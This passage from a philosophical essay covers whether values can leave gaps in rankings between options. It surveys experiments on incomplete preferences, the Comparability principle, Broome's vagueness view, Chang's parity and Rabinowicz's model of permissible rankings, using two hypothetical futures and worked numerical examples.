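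Surveys like these can show that the judgements aren't peculiar to philosophers, but not that the judgements are true. A person who ticks "neither better nor worse" may be unsure, indifferent or bored. Reuter and Messerli accept that hypothetical answers may not match what people do, and that a proper test would make participants live with the result of their choices. Such a test would be easy to run with coffee and tea, but expensive and unethical with careers.

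### Paying people for their answers

Economists have run experiments with real money, but most of these experiments force people to choose, so a person who can't rank two options has to take one anyway. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposed remedy, which is to see whether people will pay a little to postpone the decision. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) used a fee of this kind, half a euro or half a pound. But the researchers recognised that people may also pay to avoid the effort of working out what they prefer.

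Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found a way to let people skip questions without penalty. More than 1,300 people compared bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank two bets, call them equally good, or say that they didn't know. The researchers used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences, then paid her according to the bet the estimate predicted she would choose in a question she never saw. This gave her a reason to answer when she knew her preference and to skip when she didn't.

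In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they couldn't rank two bets, but such answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Doubt about the odds was not the main cause. 36% of people who felt sure of the odds said they couldn't rank some bets, compared with 43% of those who felt unsure, and telling people the exact probability didn't change the overall share. Nielsen and Rigotti infer that people were mostly unsure how much risk they wanted to take, which more information about the bets wouldn't resolve. These were simple bets for small sums, which people should rarely find impossible to rank. When the researchers made the options more complex and ambiguous, 76% of people said they couldn't rank some of them.

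When the same people had to make the comparisons without skipping any, they broke transitivity far more often, and 95% of them reversed at least one preference they had stated when they could skip. Nielsen and Rigotti treat the reversals as signs of gaps that people hadn't noticed, because reversals were most common on the questions that others skipped. This is some evidence for gaps, but people also make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Inconsistency is too common to show a gap by itself. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the investment choices of 154 people and found only 20 whose choices were perfectly consistent with maximising any utility function.

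Other experimenters have tried to rule out these rival explanations. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) separates indifference from indecision by letting people choose several items from a menu, since someone who is indifferent loses nothing by choosing them all. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) found that about half of its subjects fitted a model of incomplete preferences, and that choice mistakes didn't explain their behaviour. *Difficult Decisions* derives limits on what people with complete preferences could choose, under very general assumptions. Choices that didn't fit standard expected utility theory usually fell outside these limits too, and such choices tended to go with deliberate randomising.

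## Two ways to deny that values leave gaps

The small improvement argument shows that there is a gap in the ranking only if the judgements it starts from are true. Philosophers who deny that there are gaps do so in two ways. Some hold that any two options must be equally good or one must be better, because that is how words like "better" work. Others hold that "better" is vague, so no verdict is clearly true in hard cases. The positions are compatible, and several philosophers hold both.

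### Comparability

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) defend Comparability, the principle that if we can assess two things for a quality, one has at least as much of it as the other. The principle covers every comparative word, including "funnier", "healthier" and "more unequal". A thing counts as assessable for a quality if it has at least as much of the quality as itself, which excludes nonsense such as asking whether the number five is bluer than the sky. P and Q are both assessable for goodness, so if Comparability is true, one of them is at least as good as the other. Completeness, as applied to "better", is a special case of Comparability.

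Their evidence comes partly from inferences that people make without hesitation. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. If Alex had no more fun than Sam, then Sam had at least as much fun as Alex. Now suppose that the two papers are incommensurable. Taylor's isn't as good as Kyle's, but Kyle's isn't better, so the inference leads from a truth to a falsehood. Anyone who believes in gaps has to explain why people don't notice this. People don't make the same mistake about other relations that leave pairs unordered. For example, nobody infers that a computer is part of a carburettor because the carburettor isn't part of the computer.

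A believer in gaps could answer that people who compare two things assume that the things can be ranked. Dorr and colleagues test this answer with "if" sentences, which usually reveal what a speaker assumes. Someone who says what Ryan will do if his Ferrari breaks down assumes that he has one. But a teacher can say that Taylor will get only an A-minus even if her paper is as good as Kyle's, without seeming to assume that the papers can be ranked.

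The inferences are good evidence about how people use "better", but they are weakest when the premise is worded as a believer in gaps would word it. Dorr and colleagues concede that the inference about the two papers doesn't seem obviously valid when its premise begins with "it is not the case that". They suggest that speakers use this longer wording to reject the claim as something one shouldn't assert, without calling it false. But a believer in gaps would choose the same wording to deny the claim without implying that Kyle's paper is better.

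### "Good" and "better"

Another argument starts from a principle called Strong Monotonicity, which links an adjective to its comparative. If Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, then Kara is healthier than Sam. Similarly, a good future is better than any future that isn't good.

This is hard to combine with gaps. Suppose there is a long series of versions of P, and in each one people live a day longer than in the one before. The earliest versions aren't good futures, because everyone dies in childhood, but the latest ones are. So somewhere in the series, a version that isn't good comes just before one that is. Believers in gaps think that one extra day rarely settles a hard comparison, so there should be some future full of new experiences that is incommensurable with both versions. But it can't be incommensurable with both, because if it is good, it is better than the version that isn't, and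 if it isn't good, it is worse than the version that is.

One way out is to say that no gap crosses the boundary between good and not good. Dorr and colleagues call such a boundary a bottleneck. In their example, the bottleneck for musical careers is a salary of $60,000. A legal career could be incommensurable with two musical careers paying slightly less, or with two paying slightly more, but never with one on each side. Nothing about weighing music against law would explain this pattern. Believers in gaps would also need bottlenecks for "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best", and eventually the bottlenecks would leave no room for gaps.

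Risberg and Carlson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintain that gaps are possible. They have room to do so because the principle is less neutral than it looks. Suppose a good future is one better than some benchmark, such as life today. Strong Monotonicity then means that if one future is better than the benchmark and another isn't, the first is better than the second. This is negative transitivity, which everyone who accepts the small improvement argument already rejects.

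Rejecting Strong Monotonicity also seems reasonable in some cases. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* describes options that combine a good feature with a bad one and are, overall, neither positive, negative nor even roughly neutral. A year of great joy and great agony might be an example. It isn't a good year, but it is far from obvious that every mildly pleasant year is better.

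So people who believe in gaps must accept that a good future can fail to be better than one that isn't good. That does sound wrong, but the argument doesn't refute their belief. They also still need to answer the separate argument from "not as good as".

### Explaining away the hard cases

Anyone who denies that there are gaps has to explain why so many people judge that neither option is better. Dorr and colleagues attribute these judgments to vagueness. People sometimes say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald, but isn't not bald either. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, so they presumably mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. "Neither career is better" may likewise mean only that neither is definitely better. Philosophers who argue for gaps tend to hedge such claims. Parfit, for instance, wrote that we "might claim" that neither option is better.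 The explanation is less convincing for Chang's desserts, because a diner can say without hedging that neither tastes better to her.

They also suspect that the small improvement argument proves too much. Suppose the head of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs. According to the argument, she is wrong unless adding one more class taught to either CV would make it the better one, but it would be pedantic to correct her for this. Perhaps "equally good" often covers a range of small differences, and people switch to a finer standard when someone mentions a small improvement. *Comparative vagueness*, which the journal *Mind* accepted in March 2026, gives comparatives a threshold of roughly this kind. But it does so by giving up some transitivity principles, and Dorr and colleagues assume transitivity throughout.

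Someone could accept all this as an account of English and introduce a technical sense of "better" that allows gaps. Dorr and colleagues don't object, but they think the original question, which uses the ordinary word, would remain. Asking instead which future there is more reason to choose wouldn't avoid their principle, because "more reason" is also a comparative. In a companion paper, they use Comparability to argue that there is almost always exactly one thing a person ought to do. They recognise that opponents may find this conclusion implausible enough to count as further evidence against the principle.

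### A ranking that nobody can know

The deciders can't infer from comparability which future is better, or whether there is a hidden fact about it. Epistemicists think there is. They hold that P becomes better than Q at an exact lifespan, perhaps 312 years and 40 days, which nobody can discover. This requires one exact rate of exchange between the values involved, but that is no stranger than their existing belief that a single cent can make the difference between a good career and one that isn't good.

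Epistemicism doesn't rule out gaps by itself. An epistemicist could hold that P is incommensurable with Q when people in P live between exactly 200 and exactly 400 years, and that nobody can know these limits. To rule this out, she needs a further principle. According to Dorr and colleagues, Flanigan and Halstead (2018) propose one that resembles Strong Monotonicity and use it to defend the claim that if epistemicism is true, options must be comparable. Epistemicism suits this kind of argument because it guarantees a sharp boundary between good futures and the rest. But anyone who can reasonably reject Strong Monotonicity can probably reject the similar principle too.

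### Broome's line of ever better options

Broome reaches the vagueness view by comparing one fixed option with a range of others, which is called the standard configuration. *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (Broome 2022) introduces it with colours. The fixed colour is a reddish orange, and the range runs from bluish purple to pure red. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange, and bluish purple is definitely less red. Between them is a zone of colours where it is unclear how each compares with the orange.

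We can hold future Q fixed and order versions of future P by how long people live, so that P100 has hundred-year lives, P400 has four-hundred-year lives, and so on. Q is clearly better than the versions of P with the shortest lives and clearly worse than those with the longest. The dispute is about the versions in between.

Broome distinguishes hard from soft incommensurateness. If it is hard, it is definitely true that neither future is better and that they aren't equally good. This is a real gap, and it is what "incommensurable" has meant so far. If it is soft, none of the three verdicts is definitely true, but only because "better" is vague. Broome thinks all incommensurateness in value is soft.

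He first argued for this in 1997, using what he called the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if it is false that Q is better than P, but not false that P is better than Q, then P is better than Q. The idea is that P has an advantage in the comparison that Q lacks, and this is enough to make it better.

In *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017), Elson sets out Broome's argument using the example of a philosophy job and a range of banking jobs. The same steps apply to P and Q.

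1. Suppose there is a real gap, so that every version from P200 to P400 is incommensurable with Q.
2. Suppose the gap has a vague edge, so that it is indeterminate whether P401 is still incommensurable with Q or is better than Q.
3. By line 1, Q isn't better than P400. Since P401 is better than P400, Q isn't better than P401 either.
4. By line 2, it isn't false that P401 is better than Q.
5. Lines 3 and 4, together with the collapsing principle, imply that P401 is better than Q.
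6. That contradicts line 2, so P401 wasn't a borderline case after all.

The same reasoning applies to any other version of P at the edge. If the principle is true, a real gap must have sharp edges. It is hard to believe that "better" is exact at 400 years when it is vague almost everywhere else, so Broome concludes that there is no gap. A zone that is vague throughout is consistent with the principle, because it isn't false there that Q is better, so the principle doesn't apply.

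Epistemicists can't use this argument. They think every claim is either true or false, so a claim that isn't false is true, which makes the collapsing principle trivial. For them, a vague edge is one whose position nobody knows, and line 4 no longer follows from line 2.

### Counterexamples to the collapsing principle

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, argues that the collapsing principle is dubious. In his main counterexample, Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf is the better speaker, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill is part of being a good philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it is indeterminate whether Alf is better or the two are equally good. The principle implies that Alf is better.

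Broome replied that the example can't test the principle because it assumes the kind of indeterminacy that the principle excludes. Constantinescu suggested restricting the principle to comparisons where it is clear which properties count. In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014), Elson avoids both replies by asking which of two groups contains more tall men, a comparison where nobody disputes what counts. Group A has ten tall men, Group B has ten plus one borderline case, and Group C has eleven.

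A definitely doesn't have more tall men than B, but it isn't false that B has more. By the collapsing principle, B does have more, so B's eleventh man must be tall. By the same reasoning, C has more tall men than B, so B's eleventh man must not be tall. The principle therefore turns an ordinary borderline case into a contradiction. Elson gives a similar example about someone who prefers large countries for holidays but doesn't care how large they are beyond that. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case.

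Broome now accepts that Elson has shown the principle is not universally true. He thinks the holiday example works only because the preference is so contrived, and that the principle may still hold in common cases. He therefore treats the principle as evidence against real gaps, but not as proof.

However, Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample using the ordinary word "heavier". A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze isn't heavier than the statue, and the statue isn't heavier than the original bronze plus the crown. Applying the collapsing principle twice implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze and lighter than the bronze plus the crown, as if it included only part of the crown. Broome could reply that what belongs to the statue is vague here, not the word "heavier",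 but his principle doesn't make that distinction.

Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, pointed out that Elson's example doesn't refute a weaker principle, which concludes only that P is at least as good as Q. This principle would still exclude real gaps with vague edges, since it implies that P401 is at least as good as Q. Broome sees no independent reason to accept it, and he seems right. Someone who believes in gaps thinks that P401 may be on the borderline between being better than Q and being incommensurable with it, and the weaker principle rules this out without justification.

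Broome also argues from gradation. As lives in P get longer within the zone, P seems to get gradually closer to being better than Q. Vagueness explains this, because P is better than Q on more and more sharpenings of "better". If the zone were a real gap, P200 and P400 would stand in the same relation to Q, since neither would be better or worse than it. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive. A believer in gaps can say that P400 is closer to being better than Q because it needs fewer extra years to become better than Q.

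### Elson's argument without the principle

Elson agrees with Broome that hard comparisons are vague, but thinks the case for this view shouldn't depend on the collapsing principle. Elson argues that vagueness in value exists anyway and already explains hard comparisons, so anyone who also believes in real gaps needs to give a reason for believing in them.

To show that value words are vague, he uses the example of a king, a merchant and a pauper who each give £5 a month to charity. The king is stingy and the pauper isn't. The merchant is a borderline case of "rich", and whether her gift is stingy depends on whether she is rich, so she must also be a borderline case of "stingy". Comparisons can inherit vagueness in the same way, but they can also be vague because the exchange rate between two considerations is vague. For example, a trip to see polar bears in Canada is more exciting than a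 beach holiday in Florida but costs more. If the exchange rate between excitement and money is vague, the Canada trip may be better on some admissible rates and the beach holiday better on others.

This explains the pattern of hard cases. A polar bear trip that was much more exciting and cost only five kronor more would be better at every admissible rate, so the choice would be easy. Exact ties between very different holidays are rare because their scores would have to be equal at every admissible rate.

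Someone who believes in gaps could look for hard comparisons that have no vague exchange rate. Suppose athletes compete in several events and we know only the order of finish in each. If one athlete wins the sprint and another wins the long jump, we have no scores to trade off. Elson doubts that real evaluations work like this. Organisers award points for each place, and most people think the difference between first and second matters more than that between thirty-first and thirty-second. With placings alone, any two athletes who each won an event would be incommensurable, yet in practice we can often say who is better.

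Elson also replies to Chang's argument that stipulation can settle borderline cases but not hard choices. Two admissions officers have one place left and two candidates, one with better test scores and the other with more volunteering. In one version, the officers must admit the better candidate. In the other, they must admit the candidate with higher scores unless that candidate has done "substantially" fewer hours of volunteering, and it is vague whether the difference is substantial. Elson thinks that in both versions the officers can only choose arbitrarily. But the example doesn't fully answer Chang, because officers looking for the better candidate could go on asking what makes a good student, and a dispute about the word "substantially" raises no similar question.

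Elson's appeal to simplicity is reasonable but limited. He says that, as far as he knows, nobody believes in such gaps outside the sphere of value, so they would be a special phenomenon invented for one purpose. Yet John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of scientific generalisations are neither equally probable nor ordered by probability, for example when one rests on more experiments and the other on more varied ones. The linguist and philosopher Hans Kamp made a similar claim about "cleverer", comparing a quick-witted person with a good solver of mathematical problems. These claims may be mistaken, but they show that believers in gaps needn't treat value as special. Elson also accepts that his argument doesn't rule out that vagueness and real gaps both exist.

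### What depends on the answer

The dispute makes only a limited difference to inquiry. If Regan is right that hard comparisons are ordinary cases of ignorance about value, more thought might reveal which future is better. On the other views it can't, though inquiry can still show that a pair is outside the zone, for example by revealing that very long lives become dull. The people choosing between P and Q already know such facts.

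The views differ more about whether a choice inside the zone could be a mistake. Assume that choosing an option is wrong exactly when the other is better.

| What is true in the zone | Could more inquiry find a verdict? | Could choosing P be a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| One future is better, or they are tied, but nobody can know which | No | Yes, and nobody would ever find out |
| "Better" is vague, and there is no hidden fact | No, because no verdict is definitely true | Not definitely, but it may not be definitely permissible either |
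| There is a real gap | No, because all three verdicts are false | No |

Broome thinks that vagueness gives the best account of mistakes. Suppose Sartre's student can stay with his mother or travel to Britain by a fairly safe route, and he stays. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. He has ended up with something definitely worse than the safe journey he turned down. If there is a real gap between staying and each of the two journeys, both choices were permissible and he made no mistake. If "better" is vague, then on every sharpening either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. So he definitely made a mistake, although there may be no answer to which choice it was.

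This doesn't mean the student must stay once he has turned down the safe journey. Williams would require him to stick to his first judgement, but Broome disagrees. If the safe journey was near the top of the zone, turning it down was close to being definitely wrong, and leaving by the dangerous journey may be a reasonable way to correct that choice. Broome compares a case where both journeys are clearly better than staying. Someone who has wrongly turned down the safe journey should then take the dangerous one.

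## Parity and the idea of several permissible rankings

Suppose there is a real gap between P and Q, so that neither future is better and they aren't equally good. Many philosophers who believe in gaps infer that the two futures are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that this doesn't follow, because options can also be on a par, a fourth way of being comparable that philosophers have overlooked.

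One possible objection to parity is that "incomparable" simply means "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good", which would make parity impossible by definition. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, answers with a story about two people fishing. One comes from a community that recognises only "better" and "worse". When the other says their fish are equally good, the first replies that the fish must be incomparable, since neither is better. He seems to have overlooked something about how fish compare, not just to be using a word differently. Chang thinks people who recognise only three relations may have made the same sort of mistake.

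She distinguishes the four relations by whether the difference in value between two options has a size and whether it favours one of them.

| How two options compare | Size of the difference | Does it favour one option? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | More than zero | Yes |
| They are equally good | Zero | No |
| They are on a par | More than zero | No |
| They are incomparable | There is no difference in value, not even a zero one | No |

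Unlike equality, parity isn't transitive. P+ is on a par with Q, and Q is on a par with P, but P+ is better than P.

It is hard to imagine a difference that has a size but favours neither side, because differences in length and weight always favour one. Chang replies that we have no reason to expect beauty or justice to work like weight. That is fair, but it shows only that parity might exist, and her main argument that it does exist is about artists.

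### Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi

Chang assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they aren't equally creative. She then imagines Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor, and a series of sculptors running from him up to Michelangelo. Each sculptor differs from the next by a small change in one aspect of creativity. Her "chaining argument" goes like this:

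1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
2. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next one too.
3. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.
4. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they aren't equally creative.
5. So they are comparable in some fourth way.

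The same reasoning applies to P and Q. We can start with a version of P in which everyone dies at thirty, which is clearly worse than Q, and lengthen the lives one day at a time.

Step 2, the key premise, rests on the principle that a small change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Chang accepts that this principle has exceptions. Suppose we call one state of affairs better than another only if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. If your well-being and mine are 10 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 10 in another, then the two states are incomparable. But if we raise your well-being in the second state from 9 to 10, it becomes better than the first, so a small change has made incomparable states comparable. Chang therefore applies her principle only where we can balance one consideration against another, and this rule forbids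 such balancing.

That restriction weakens the argument, because her opponents may doubt that we can balance musical creativity against sculptural creativity. They can say that Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi only because Talentlessi is bad at everything, so there is nothing to balance. Once a sculptor is good enough to surpass Mozart in some respect, we do have to balance the two kinds of creativity, and the artists might no longer be comparable. Chang answers that no general rule seems to make artists incomparable in the way that the rule about well-being makes the two states incomparable.

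The small changes also mustn't introduce a new value. For example, if a lawyer's salary rises from $82,000 to $515,600, she may join the upper class, which could affect how her career compares with a hang glider's. Similarly, people in P might eventually live long enough to know their distant descendants. Chang needs only one series without this problem, and the sculptor example seems to be one.

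### Is the chaining argument a sorites?

The chaining argument looks like the argument that a million grains of wheat don't make a heap. Chang points out that sound arguments can have this form too. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number we reach by counting up from zero is a natural number. The form causes trouble only when the key word is vague, and she suggests that "comparable" isn't vague because, unlike "bald", it has no degrees.

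Chang doesn't claim that this settles the matter, and it shouldn't, because something that doesn't come in degrees can still have borderline cases. Death doesn't come in degrees, for example, but it can be unclear whether a dying patient has died yet.

She also gives two arguments that hard cases aren't borderline cases. The first is that they feel different. If Herbert is borderline bald, we are about as willing to call him bald as not bald. With Mozart and Michelangelo, we are inclined to say that neither is more creative, but not also that one of them is. The second, which she finds more telling, is that we can settle borderline cases by stipulation but not hard cases. We could toss a coin to decide whether to count Herbert as bald, but not to decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo.

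In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) replies that both arguments address the wrong kind of vagueness. Even if Mozart and Michelangelo aren't a borderline case of anything, the word "comparable" may still have a vague boundary somewhere in the series. A billionaire is definitely rich and a pauper definitely isn't, but nobody can say which pound makes a person rich. In the same way, Mozart could be definitely comparable with Talentlessi and definitely incomparable with Michelangelo, with borderline cases in between. Chang's principle would then seem true for the same reason as the claim that one pound can't make anyone rich.

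If the boundary is sharp instead, one small change does make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart. Chang's principle rules this out, so she would have to defend it on other grounds, because the series of sculptors would not support it.

Elson doesn't claim to have proved that the argument is a sorites. We know that the heap argument is flawed because a million grains obviously make a heap, but it isn't obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. His objection still seriously weakens the argument, because it was supposed to persuade people who think the two artists are incomparable, and those people can now explain why its key premise seems true.

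### Parfit's imprecise equality

Parfit had a similar idea, which he first called rough comparability and later imprecision. He thought that neither Proust nor Keats could be the greater writer, and that they couldn't be exactly equally great either. If two painful ordeals are equally intense and one lasts twice as long, the longer one may be exactly twice as bad. But if they differ greatly in both length and intensity, there is no exact truth about how much worse one is. He called two things imprecisely equally good when neither is better and a small improvement to one needn't make it better than the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he insisted that this imprecision comes neither from vague concepts nor from ignorance.

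Chang reads Parfit as keeping the usual three relations (better, worse and equally good) but allowing each to be precise or imprecise. She objects that things that are imprecisely equal aren't equal, even though something imprecisely better is still better. P+ and P are both imprecisely equal to Q, but P+ is better than P, which would be impossible if both were equal to Q. She concludes that imprecise equality is a fourth relation and that Parfit should call it parity.

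Chang is right about the logic, but Parfit could accept the new name and change little else in his view. They also disagree about whether very different things can ever be exactly equal. Parfit thought they couldn't. Chang suggests that coffee with whisky and coffee with chocolate might be, if someone's enjoyment is so coarse that any improvement to one drink would make it more enjoyable than the other.

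The difference between parity and incomparability matters more to Chang, because she thinks reasons can justify a choice only between comparable options. If P and Q are on a par, people can still choose rationally, for instance by committing themselves to one future.

### Required and permissible preferences

Joshua Gert explained parity without appealing to differences that have a size but no direction. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) develops his idea within the fitting-attitude analysis, which says that a thing is valuable if people ought to favour it. A future P is better than another future Q if people are required to prefer P. The two are equally good if people are required to be indifferent between them. They are on a par if preferring either one is permissible.

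Gert gave each option a range of permissible strengths of preference and counted one option as better when its whole range is above the other's. This fails if the futures P and Q can be slightly improved, to P+ and Q+, and both versions of P are on a par with both versions of Q. Since P+ is better than P, its range is entirely above P's. Q's range must overlap both, so it extends above the top of P's. Q+'s range is entirely above Q's, so it is entirely above P's too. That makes Q+ better than P, although the two are supposed to be on a par.

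Rabinowicz avoids the problem by using whole rankings. One option is better than another if it is higher in every permissible ranking, and two options are on a par if some permissible rankings put one higher and some put the other higher.

Rabinowicz also allows rankings with gaps, where a person neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Two options are incomparable if a gap is the only permissible attitude. His most promising example is *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must choose which of her children will live. Perhaps she ought neither to prefer saving one child over the other nor to be indifferent. Any combination of the four attitudes (preferring the first option, preferring the second, indifference and a gap) might be permissible, as long as at least one is, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Rabinowicz doubts that all fifteen occur.

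Some critics think Rabinowicz has misdescribed preference. If preferring P to Q involves judging that P is better, then nobody who knows that P and Q are on a par can properly prefer either. Rossi (2017) discusses this objection in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations*. In the 2009 paper, Rabinowicz treats a preference as a disposition to choose, which doesn't require judging that one option is better. He later acknowledged that his model faced several objections, and redefined preferring one option as favouring it more than the other.

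Johan Gustafsson objects that every value relation should have a matching preference relation. Preferring matches "better" and indifference matches "equally good", but Rabinowicz's account has no single attitude that matches parity. Gustafsson proposes that preferences can be on a par too, and that two options are on a par when people are required to have that attitude to them. Rossi (2015), in *Value and Preference Relations*, finds none of Gustafsson's arguments convincing. The matching principle seems to assume what Rabinowicz denies, that there is always one attitude people ought to have. Still, Gustafsson's account suits the people choosing between P and Q, who after years of thought have no preference and aren't indifferent. Rabinowicz would have to say that they have a gap in their preferences, which is one of several attitudes they are permitted to have.

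Chang has a different reservation, that the model depends on understanding value through fitting attitudes. Someone who thinks we ought to prefer P because it is better, and not the other way round, will want parity explained differently.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the people choosing now score the two futures for familiarity and new experience, on a scale with no upper limit. P gets 8 for familiarity and 4 for new experience, while Q gets 4 and 8. Any weight on familiarity from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, with the rest going to new experience.

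At a weight of 0.4, P scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 and Q scores 6.4. At 0.6, P scores 6.4 and Q scores 5.6. It is therefore permissible to prefer either future, and the two are on a par. Indifference is also permissible, since both futures score 6 at a weight of 0.5.

Raising P's familiarity score to 8.5 improves P at every permissible weight, but at a weight of 0.4 P still scores below Q, 5.8 to 6.4. The table shows the results for other values of P's familiarity score, with Q's totals fixed at 6.4 and 5.6.

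| P's familiarity score | P's total at weight 0.4 | P's total at weight 0.6 | Share of permissible weights that favour P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0% |
| 7 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 14% |
| 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 50% |
| 8.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 65% |
| 9.5 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 89% |
| 10.5 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 100% |

P is better than Q only if P's familiarity score is above 10. At exactly 10, P ties with Q at a weight of 0.4 and ranks higher at every other permissible weight, so P is neither better than Q nor equally good. Rabinowicz would still call P at least as good as Q, because preferring Q is not permissible. He concludes that the usual definition of "at least as good as", which is "better or equally good", is wrong.

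A supervaluationist could do the same arithmetic but would treat each weight as a sharpening of "better". She would say "P is better" is neither true nor false when P scores 8.5. Rabinowicz would say it is false, because he takes it to mean that every permissible ranking puts P higher. We can't tell from the numbers which of them is right. Chang thinks the weights aren't sharpenings, because people who disagree about whether originality matters more than clarity in philosophy aren't just using words differently.

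### Degrees of commensurability

The last column of the table illustrates an idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz's *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021), that options can be closer to or further from being commensurable, depending on how far the permissible rankings agree. Einstein and Bach may be incommensurable as geniuses. It is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier again over Schumann, and obvious that he was a greater genius than Salieri. If nearly all permissible rankings put one option above another, Hájek and Rabinowicz call it "almost better".

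This gives believers in gaps a further answer to Broome's argument from gradation. Versions of P that score 7 and 9.5 are both on a par with Q, but the one that scores 9.5 is much closer to being better than Q.

A series of changes that are each almost better can make things worse overall. Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine four populations, each larger than the one before but listening to worse music. In order, they listen to Bach, Strauss, the saxophonist Kenny G and a local army band. Suppose there are three permissible rankings. On each, the music at some point becomes so bad that no increase in numbers can make up for it, but that point differs between rankings.

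| | First ranking | Second ranking | Third ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| Second | Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| Third | Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| Worst | Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Two of the three rankings put Strauss above Bach, two put Kenny G above Strauss, and two put the army band above Kenny G, yet all three put Bach above the army band. If two-thirds seems too few for "almost better", a longer series can make each majority as large as we like. With 101 populations and 100 rankings built in the same way, each population is better than the one before it in 99 rankings, but the last is worse than the first in all 100.

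Hájek and Rabinowicz use this to resist an argument of Parfit's in which populations grow while their quality of life slowly falls. Each step seems to be an improvement, so the last population, a vast number of lives barely worth living, seems to be better than the first. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Hájek and Rabinowicz answer that some steps are only almost improvements. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, agree that degrees add structure that Parfit's imprecise equality lacked, but argue that using them to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has serious drawbacks.

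When there are infinitely many permissible weights, the percentages also depend on how we count them. The table counts every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 equally. We could instead ask how many points of new experience one point of familiarity is worth, which ranges from about 0.67 to 1.5. If we count every exchange rate in that range equally, the original P wins on 60% of the permissible rankings instead of 50%, even though the futures haven't changed. So "P wins on most permissible rankings" may just reflect how we chose to count. Whether P wins on all of them doesn't depend on that choice.

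### Which rankings are permissible?

Hájek and Rabinowicz call a preference permissible if it isn't unfitting, and a preference is unfitting if people ought not to have it. A preference can be legal, socially acceptable and even morally permissible but still be unfitting. This definition doesn't explain why 0.4 is a permissible weight and 0.35 isn't.

Small changes to the range of permissible weights can decide the outcome. If P's familiarity score is 9, the futures are on a par when the lowest permissible weight is 0.4, but P is better when the lowest is 0.45. People who already favour P therefore have a motive to call low weights unreasonable.

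They can't settle the dispute by saying that low weights are impermissible because P is better. On this analysis, P is better only if it ranks higher in every permissible ranking, so the argument would be circular. Rabinowicz recognises that the analysis risks circularity if we can't explain what is fitting without relying on the concept of value. A reward for having a preference doesn't make the preference fitting. If a billionaire promised to cure malaria provided that everyone preferred Q, people would have an excellent reason to prefer it, but that wouldn't make Q a better future.

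Asking people may help, but it doesn't solve the problem. A panel of experts would produce a spread of weights, as would an ensemble of AI models trained separately to predict human ratings. But some of the experts may be mistaken, and there may be reasonable weights that none of them holds. The people choosing need a reason to exclude a weight, such as evidence that its supporters have misunderstood what life in P would be like. Once they have run out of such reasons, the remaining weights are the best available guide to what is permissible.

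Even then, the range is unlikely to have exact edges. Rabinowicz allows for this by letting the set of permissible rankings have several sharpenings. Suppose it is unclear where between 0.38 and 0.42 the lowest permissible weight falls. On every sharpening, P is on a par with Q if it scores 9 for familiarity and better than Q if it scores 11. If P scores 10, it is better than Q on some sharpenings and on a par with it on others, so it is indeterminate which relation holds.

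Broome's collapsing principle would rule out a real gap with a vague edge, but Rabinowicz can reject the principle because it has counterexamples. His model shows that gaps and vagueness can coexist. It does not show that P and Q are on a par, because someone who thinks there is only one permissible ranking, and that it is vague, can accept the same scores.

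## Why unprecedented options are harder to rank

Two ordinary careers can be on a par, so the case for unsettled choices doesn't yet depend on the strangeness of future Q. Q contains senses and emotions that no one has ever had, which perhaps makes it harder to rank. A sceptic will answer that novelty only makes people ignorant. Someone who has never eaten a mango can't say whether she prefers mangoes to pears, but she can find out by eating one. Novelty adds more than ignorance only if a new option can remain unranked by people's values even when they know everything about it.

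### Words that nobody has had to apply

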